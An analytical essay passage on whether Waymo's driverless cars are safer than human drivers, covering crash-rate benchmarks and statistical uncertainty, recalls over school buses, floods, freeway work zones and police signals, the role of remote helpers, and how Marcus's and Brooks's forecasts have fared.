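The choice of benchmark matters a lot in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates there and in Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. If the fourth step gives too much weight to dangerous streets, the San Francisco figure overstates the reduction.

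### What Waymo's studies found

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the main peer-reviewed study, part of Waymo's own research, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo (2025) summarises the results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The company credits much of the reduction at intersections to how its cars respond to drivers who run red lights.

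Waymo's latest release applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are the injury crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
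| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes are now by far the largest group. The phantom braking that Cummings described would make these crashes more likely. But human drivers also rear-end each other often, and Waymo's total is still about half the human total.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. If driverless cars reduce one type of crash by more than the average, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The paper finds its results consistent with the large reductions Waymo reports for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method doesn't show how low the overall crash rate is, but it's a useful check on which types fell most.

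The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using third-party liability claims instead of police reports. In these claims, someone seeks compensation from the party they hold responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers from the same zip codes, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which often have automatic braking and similar aids, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer. So the age of the human drivers' cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

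### How certain is the serious-injury figure?

Serious crashes are rare, so chance has a large effect on the count. In its figures for the end of 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 170.7 million miles than expected from human drivers, a reduction of 92.11%. That implies about 38 expected crashes (35 ÷ 0.9211) and 3 actual ones. The published human rate of 0.22 crashes per million miles also gives about 38 over that distance.

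If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the long-run average for that distance is λ crashes, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k ÷ k!

The standard 95% range for λ is 0.62 to 8.77. Waymo would have had 3 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time if λ were 0.62, and 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if λ were 8.77. Dividing both limits by 38 gives a range of about 2% to 23% of the human rate, which probably contains Waymo's true rate if the benchmark is right.

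The same calculation gives a narrower range, 1% to 15%, for the June 2026 figures. Waymo reports 95% fewer, or 55 fewer, which implies about 58 expected and again 3 observed.

So the count stayed at 3 while Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes. At its earlier rate, Waymo would be expected to have one or two more, but it would have none about a fifth of the time by chance. Later updates could also add crashes from these months, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one before publication.

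The ranges don't account for error in the benchmark, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's 3 serious crashes would still be about 90% fewer than the 29 expected from human drivers.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with human drivers'. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's simplest test. But that test assumes no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash that involved a Waymo car.

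### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. At least two of the three had to agree on each judgement, or they settled it by discussion.

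The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash, as when a car ran over small debris. Of the remaining 736, they judged that only 22% might have been reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

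IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as in Waymo's own release. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. Most of the remaining rear-end crashes are therefore probably ones in which another vehicle hit the Waymo. These figures show no sign that the cars brake so erratically that people keep running into them.

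The results varied widely by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistent standards for what gets reported to police. The benchmark may also make the reduction look smaller, because IIHS used the rate for the whole urban area, which includes quieter places than the streets Waymo drove, and didn't reweight it as Waymo does. The true figure for San Francisco may well lie between 35% and Waymo's 90%, although the two figures measure different kinds of crash.

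IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage figures, and the judgements about what people would report are subjective. Teoh and colleagues also warn that nobody can keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow.

### Would a professional driver be a fairer comparison?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Robotaxis mostly replace taxis and Ubers, whose drivers may be much better than average.

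*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a July 2026 report by Open Plans with a transport research programme at Hunter College, made this objection. It claimed that New York's for-hire vehicles had serious or fatal crashes one-fourteenth as often as the city's average vehicle. On that basis, Waymo's rate was 1.5 times the for-hire fleet's. For all injury crashes, Waymo's rate was about 67% lower.

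The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Waymo had already objected that the report compared different kinds of data and different cities.

The claim was weak even before the retraction because it rested on only three Waymo crashes. With so few crashes, the Poisson range around the ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.3 to 4.4. One of the three had nothing to do with how the Waymo drove. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025 when a human driver hit the line of stopped cars at 98 mph. The impact killed someone in another car, which bumped the Waymo.

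It would still be useful to compare Waymo with professional drivers, but the company says there are no public data that would allow a reliable comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers. For now, its figures support the claim that its cars are safer than the traffic around them, but don't show how they compare with a sober, attentive professional.

### What the figures leave out

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that account for mileage above simple lists of incidents, but says their value depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads and conditions. Waymo's cars drive only on streets it has mapped, as Quartz (2026) also notes. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are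 higher late at night.

Waymo's many empty miles can't explain much of the 82% reduction in injury crashes, even though a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Waymo counts injuries to everyone in a crash, inside its car or not. Airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether a robotaxi has passengers, are also down by 82%.

Some safety advocates also consider the data incomplete, Hawkins reported for The Verge. Crash rates don't include the harm a robotaxi can do without hitting anything, such as by blocking a junction or holding up an ambulance.

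### What a low crash rate shows about rare cases

Marcus replies to every improvement in self-driving cars that there is always something new. Waymo's record is consistent with that, but it limits how much the new situations can matter. Suppose a thousand different situations each come up once in a billion miles. A fleet that drives 271 million miles will meet only about a quarter of them. But together they come up once in a million miles, so the fleet will have faced one of them about 271 times, usually one it had never met before. If Waymo's cars usually failed dangerously in new situations, there should have been far more than three serious crashes.

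This is also fairly good evidence of how robotaxis will handle the next surprise, as long as the roads, weather and software are similar. It is much weaker evidence of how they will handle their first winter in Denver.

A low average crash rate can also hide poor performance in odd situations. Suppose odd situations cause 5% of human drivers' serious crashes, and ordinary faults such as speeding and drink cause the rest. A robotaxi that avoided every ordinary crash but had twice as many serious crashes as people in odd situations would still have 90% fewer overall, which is within the range for Waymo's results. The critics could therefore be right that the cars handle odd situations worse than people do, even though the cars are much safer overall. Researchers would have to compare robotaxis and people in those situations alone to settle the question, and public records of human crashes contain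 too little detail for that.

Software also fails differently from people, because thousands of robotaxis share the same software and can make the same mistake on the same day. Koopman told Streetsblog NYC in April 2026 that a big software change can bring new problems. Waymo's headline figures combine every software version it has used without a driver since 2020, so a fault introduced in the latest one could take months to show up in the average.

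## Which rare situations still defeat robotaxis?

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled stopped school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. In the bus, flood and police cases, the car detected what mattered but responded wrongly. Nearly all the detailed evidence is about Waymo, which filed a recall over each of these failures.

In a software recall, a company notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and fixes it by changing the software, usually without taking the cars off the road. The notice can come long after the fix. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and other hard-to-see barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo had updated every affected car by late December 2024 but did not recall the 1,212 vehicles until May 2025. The law requires a notice even for a defect already fixed, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo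 issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The number of recalls is therefore a poor guide to how many faults remain. The filings are the best source on what went wrong, although Waymo writes them.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected this, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

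The cars recognised the buses, but Waymo had also designed them not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. The priority-vehicle feature was older and had not caused this behaviour before, so a routine update introduced the fault, and Waymo's testing did not catch it.

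Austin's school district counted 19 school-bus violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's Topka (2025). One car passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it and was still in the road, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Media reports had already prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Its filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, and mentions no temporary limit on driving at school times.

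It's unclear how well the fix worked. The district complained that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring it about software updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. But a year later NHTSA opened a review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

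The fix probably helped, but it did not end the problem. Most incidents could fall after the fix even if it made them much rarer, because the fault was in the fleet for only about two months beforehand, while the period since then is about a year, with more cars on the road. At least one incident may also have a different cause. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a remote worker mistakenly confirmed to a stopped car that no children were present. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches the violation.

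### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

This case supports Marcus's argument for explicit rules better than the overturned trailer did. The software had already recognised the water, so a rule against entering water that might be impassable would have kept the car out. Like Uber's emergency braking, such a rule would cause false alarms, in this case whenever the software mistook a puddle for a flood. Waymo hasn't publicly explained why its software slowed the car but didn't stop it.

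Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and tightening its weather controls to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater without improving their ability to judge it. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy. Waymo does not appear to have announced that remedy since.

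The temporary limit may not have been wide enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Water can rise on a street that no map or forecast has marked as risky, and the car then has to make the same judgement that went wrong in San Antonio.

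### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and within a year construction and police activity had both caused trouble. Its executives had known roughly what might go wrong. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and reports that engineering director Pierre Kreitmann mentioned construction and police activity.

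The first failures were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones they had not recognised. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS News that his car sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

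Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June it had sent all of them software that recognised work zones better, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix, so the June date may refer to driving without passengers. Both dates are well before the next failures.

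*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three Waymo cars entered a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere else. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which Waymo is keeping off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

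Waymo issued both the June and November recalls because cars had driven into freeway lanes closed to traffic, but a different bug might well be responsible for the newer incidents. Waymo filed the November recall separately and included its sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. It attributes the newer incidents to "unusual circumstances", in the wording of Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The DMV described them as recurring and pointed out that they came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Whatever the cause, the June update did not keep cars out of freeway work zones as it was supposed to.

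### Police on the road

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break. During a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris. Several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after he moved to California. He slowed down anyway, because he could tell that the police officer swerving in front of him wanted him to.

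Of these incidents, the traffic break best fits Marcus's argument, and it closely resembles his parade example. Most drivers have no rule for a traffic break and few memories of one, but they can tell what the police want.

On 8 May, a Waymo car correctly stopped at an intersection when one of the officers directing traffic gave a hand signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

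The car's networks evidently recognized the signal correctly. Thirumalai's post that August gave an officer directing traffic as an example of what the slow pathway is for. But the software apparently stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe similarly lost information it already had, discarding a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her.

Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It filed the recall, also for 4,488 vehicles, later that month, after discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic. None of the accounts mentions a temporary limit.

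### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

Suppose someone who drives 12,000 miles a year comes to an impassable flooded road once every ten years, or once every 120,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so at the same rate it would come to more than 30 such roads a week. A company with thousands of cars therefore needs a reliable way to handle floods almost at once, even though one driver can go decades without learning how.

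The real incidents also cluster in time. A storm can flood many roads in one evening. A closed lane stays closed for every car that arrives that night, and if one car misreads the cones, the next probably will too. The 13 work-zone entries that Waymo dated in its June filing happened on three days. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also stalled many Waymo cars at once.

By the summer, Waymo had at least 13 recordings of its own cars entering work zones, and it could generate variations of each in simulation, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failures in October and November. More likely, the layout of cones, signs and lanes varies so much that a fix for one set of closures doesn't reliably work for the next. That would support Marcus's view that neural networks generalise poorly, at least for this kind of scene. But Waymo hasn't published its diagnosis, and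 the November fault may lie in how the software ranks competing risks.

### Do the failures stay contained?

Critics can point out that new territory keeps producing new failures. Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes after expanding to freeways, and with a flood after expanding to San Antonio. Expansion doesn't explain the other cases as well, since Waymo had driven among school buses and police officers for years. It's more damaging that some failures recurred after Waymo had acted on them.

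In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo describes its November recalls as "standard steps" as it moves into more complex environments. A defender could add that the company finds its faults early, that they rarely hurt anyone, and that it can restrict the whole fleet within days, but the dates support only some of this.

| Failure | First known incident | Temporary limit | Permanent fix |
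|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the filing | Update in November 2025, which NHTSA is reviewing |
| Freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions in April, and again on 19 May | Update in June 2026, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| Flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | Weather and map limits the same day | None announced |
| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Update from mid-September to 6 November 2026 |
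| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | California's ban on 11 November, then Waymo's own national pause | In development |

Waymo acted within a day of the flood and of the May work-zone entries. In the autumn, its cars entered closed lanes for weeks before California banned them from freeways. Waymo took more than six weeks to begin fixing the school-bus fault and about four months to begin fixing the hand-signal fault.

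Narrowing the operating domain works best when a hazard is confined to a type of road or can be forecast. A company can easily keep its cars off freeways, but it can't keep them away from police officers, who may step into any intersection. School buses are somewhere in between, because Waymo could have stopped driving during the hours Austin requested, but it would have lost passengers at busy times.

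The defenders have a stronger case on injuries. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn freeway incidents, the car in the flood was empty, and the fleet's injury rate remains far below that of human drivers. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Federal investigators are still examining that crash, which is not part of any of these recalls.

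Still, the lack of collisions on closed freeways is weak evidence of safety. If we apply Kalra and Paddock's formula to entries instead of miles, eleven entries without a collision can't rule out a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. Hogan doesn't expect a robotaxi in a closed lane to do much damage, because the cars are good at avoiding collisions. But people work on foot in those lanes, and the DMV had reason to call the cars an "imminent hazard".

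Overall, the failures fit Cummings's account better than Marcus's. In most of them, a car on a fairly ordinary road had to choose between two reasonable aims, such as waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way, and chose badly. The traffic break is the clearest exception. Explicit rules would not necessarily prevent these bad choices, because rules can also conflict, and somebody still has to decide which takes priority.

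Hogan expects Waymo to work through such problems "recall by recall". That will succeed only if each fix also covers the next variation of the same problem, and within four months of the June work-zone update, the cars failed in a variation it didn't cover. California will let the cars back onto its freeways once Waymo shows that they can handle work zones and emergency vehicles. If they return and stay out of closed lanes for a year or so, the autumn failures will look like the result of one bad fix. A third freeway recall would make that explanation much less plausible.

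## Are robotaxis driverless enough to refute the critics?

Remote workers don't steer or brake Waymo cars in traffic, but they do give advice when the software requests help in unclear situations, and Waymo won't say how often this happens. This makes the cars a weaker counterexample to the critics than their ride numbers suggest. They still count as one, because the remote workers mostly handle problems that leave time to respond and can do little to prevent a sudden crash.

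### What a remote helper does

Most public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026, including Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote helpers can only make suggestions, which the truck follows only if it finds a safe way to do so.

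Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement. A car sends a request in an ambiguous situation where more context might help, even if it could confidently go ahead alone. A helper looks at the camera feeds and answers, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean or empty. In harder cases, the helper proposes a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the proposal or wait, as one car did when it detected a cyclist about to cross the path a helper had suggested.

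In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a video link, so delay is dangerous. Waymo's signals take about 250 milliseconds each way between a car and its helpers abroad. A car at 40 mph covers about 15 feet in that time, and a remote driver's response would take just as long to reach the car. The same delay hardly matters when the helpers only advise the car, because it keeps sensing the road and controlling itself while it waits.

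Some companies do allow a little remote driving. Tesla's helpers can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist in the United States move a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

Helpers can also cause mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it wrong information. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The objection is fair, because a car that needs a helper to tell it whether children are present may not be able to detect a wrong answer.

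### How often do the cars ask?

Cruise gave the clearest figures in November 2023, after a press report about its dependence on human helpers. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that people assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time. A spokesperson said an assistance session began every four to five miles, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), a copy of a CNBC report. If the cars averaged 10 mph, a session began every 24 to 30 minutes and, given Vogt's figure, lasted between half a minute and just over a minute. Vogt said many sessions ended before the helper had looked, because the cars requested help before it was clear they needed it.

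The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reported that Cruise had one helper for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times gave a much higher figure of 1.5 workers per car, but this included the company's whole operations staff.

In February 2026, Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. About half the helpers work in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The specialists who deal with crashes and the police are all in the United States.

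The figure of 43 flatters Waymo, because some of those 3,000 cars are parked or charging. The mileage allows a better estimate:

1. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week.
2. Dividing 4 million miles by 11,760 hours gives about 340 miles of driving for each hour of a helper's time.
3. If the cars average 15 mph, which is an assumption, covering 340 miles in an hour takes about 23 cars. So about 23 cars are driving for each helper on duty.
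4. Even if every helper were busy all the time, with one car each, people could be assisting at most 1 in 23 cars, or about 4% of driving time.

| | Cruise, November 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a session begins | Every 4 to 5 miles | Withheld |
| Share of driving time with help | 2% to 4% | Withheld, but at most about 4% on the estimate above |
| Cars per helper | 15 to 20 | 43 in the fleet, perhaps 23 on the road |

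These figures rule out the idea that people secretly drive the cars, since 70 people can't drive 1,600 cars at once. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* makes the same point and contrasts Waymo's ratio with the one remote operator per three cars that Chinese regulators long required.

But the figures don't show that Waymo's cars request help less often than Cruise's did. If a typical response takes 30 seconds, Waymo has enough helpers to handle a request every three miles. The company says that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper responds. It calls the rate a trade secret, and all seven companies refused to give Markey their rates.

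His office also objects that helpers in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in the rules of the American roads where its cars drive. How often the cars need a person matters much more to the argument about deep learning than where that person is.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 showed that robotaxis can get stuck when many of them request help at once. It began in the late morning and by nightfall had put out traffic lights across large parts of the city. Drivers there must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Waymo had designed its software to do the same, but many of its cars stood still and blocked busy intersections.

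Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes Waymo's explanation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights that day, but at some of them they first requested confirmation from a helper that they should go. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over.

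The total amount of work doesn't look impossible. If Waymo had 70 helpers that day, as it did two months later, and all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, each helper would have had 50 minutes of work. The trouble was probably the timing. Seventy people can answer about 140 such questions a minute, and a queue builds up if questions arrive faster. Brooks suspects that Waymo had too few people on duty, but the company hasn't said how many were working or whether it called in more.

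So the service depended on human help that day, but it's less clear that the cars' driving ability did. They could apparently apply the rule for dark traffic lights, and had done so thousands of times. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and said it would update the fleet so the cars could act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks thinks the confirmations look like a debugging feature that should have become unnecessary before Waymo put so many cars on the road. If the cars get through the next big power cut without stalling or crashing, Waymo was probably just being too cautious.

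The power cut also exposed a weakness in relying on a small remote staff to help a large fleet. This works only if the cars need help at different times, but in a citywide emergency they all need it at once. Brooks worries about an earthquake, which could also bring down the mobile network. Waymo says a car that loses contact can pull over in a suitable place by itself. That would avoid the worst of December's jams, but the city would still lose the service when people might need it most.

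### What counts as driverless?

In November 2023, just after the Cruise disclosures, Marcus proposed a category between driver assistance and true self-driving, which he called "remotely-assisted driving". He described it as "basically just driver assist, but with the assistant outside the car".

The comparison overlooks that Waymo's software has to detect when it is in trouble, because its helpers don't watch the cars between requests. With driver assistance, the person has to notice when the software is about to make a mistake. Some sceptics who deny that Waymo is fully autonomous are still impressed that its cars usually ask for help when they need it. Marcus would expect a system that is "lousy at outliers" to find this difficult.

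Brooks makes a similar argument to Marcus. When Cruise admitted that people helped its cars a few per cent of the time, he wrote in capitals that this was not driverless, and he assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. He also points out that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger has left open. Such jobs add to Waymo's costs but don't involve driving the car.

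Brooks has a better example from his own street. In November 2025 an empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out from the back. A human driver would have understood the scene at once. Brooks walked towards the car each time to make it back up. After a long pause it turned round and left. He infers that a human had finally told it where to go, which may be right, but he had no way to check.

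Karpathy said in October 2025 that robotaxi companies hadn't really removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Defenders of the industry reply that an occasional question doesn't turn a helper into a driver. Waymo has compared asking for help to phoning a friend. Miller (2026), in *Normalize talking about the human–AV partnership*, complains that people greeted Waymo's testimony about the Philippines with "gotcha" satisfaction. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that even a few requests an hour are not a safety matter and don't make the business unviable. But Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, is right that someone who picks the lane or proposes the path makes a major decision about where the car goes.

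By the usual engineering definition, Waymo's cars are driverless. The SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, so a Level 4 car may receive remote advice as long as it drives itself and can stop safely without help. Brooks says the promises made about Level 4 went further than this, and many people who heard them probably agreed with him.

Neither definition settles the argument about rare situations, because a car could drive itself 98% of the time and still need a person for the situations Marcus has in mind. The argument depends on which rare situations the software handles alone. If a pedestrian runs out from behind a bus, the car has to react long before a helper could answer, and Waymo says its cars' requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions. The low crash rate is therefore mostly due to the software, although helpers may prevent some crashes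 by keeping cars out of trouble. At a blocked lane or a dark traffic light, however, the car can stop and request help, so getting through successfully is weak evidence that the software interpreted the scene correctly.

### How Marcus's forecasts turned out

Marcus's post of November 2023 contains enough forecasts to score, though few have dates.

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People will probably see the industry as an "epic fail" in a few years | Wrong | Waymo provides about half a million paid rides a week |
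| Uber and Lyft can stop worrying that machines will cut them out | Wrong | Waymo sells rides through its own app in several cities |
| Uber and Lyft will need human drivers for quite some time | Right | Robotaxis serve only a small number of cities |
| Level 5 is a long way off | Right so far | No company has a Level 5 car |
| Transformers won't deliver Level 5 | Open | They haven't yet, but the forecast has no end date |
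| Transformers won't take humans out of the loop | Depends on the definition | Nobody needs to be in the car, but helpers remain |
| Remote driving will be too slow for highways | Depends on the definition | Waymo has carried passengers on freeways, but with advice instead of remote driving |
| Quite possibly, nobody will make a profit soon | Open | "Quite possibly" and "soon" leave a lot of room |
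| Private cars won't earn money as robotaxis this decade | Open | The decade has more than three years to run |

The "epic fail" forecast looked right for a while. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Cruise did fail, as Argo had before it. But Marcus expected rare situations and poor reasoning to crush the whole industry, and three years later the leading company is still expanding, despite its troubles with closed lanes and school buses. He did say "likely", and a few years could mean slightly more than three, but the industry would have to collapse suddenly for the forecast to come true.

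The evidence on Uber and Lyft is more mixed. In Austin and Atlanta, people book Waymo's cars through Uber, so robotaxis have brought Uber some business as well as competition. But in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, Waymo has its own app and doesn't need Uber.

Marcus's claim about transformers was better supported. Waymo relies on them, and its cars still run only in certain places, with people on call. But no number of limited successes can refute a forecast about Level 5, which could stay true for decades even if robotaxis replaced most city taxis.

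His complaint about secrecy has held up best. He wrote that nobody had published clean data on self-driving without remote help. He guessed that Waymo was better than Cruise but said the size of the gap was unknown, and it still is.

### How Brooks's forecasts turned out

Brooks made his forecasts on 1 January 2018 and gave most of them an earliest possible date. These are the ones about driverless cars that matter most here:

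| Forecast | No earlier than | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | Right, unless Waymo's 2020 service in a Phoenix suburb counts |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open, but probably right |
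| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Depends on the definition |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | 2027, but by 2031 | Open |

The first forecast has two dates because *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) gives 2022, while Brooks's latest scorecard gives 2021. The difference doesn't affect the verdict.

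Brooks's forecasts were more accurate than those of almost every executive who named a date, partly because of how he framed them. A forecast that a technology will arrive no earlier than 2021 is wrong only if it arrives sooner, so it is right even if the technology never arrives. For example, he correctly predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. But he admits that he expected driverless cars to get onto freeways by using such lanes, and nobody seems to be working on them.

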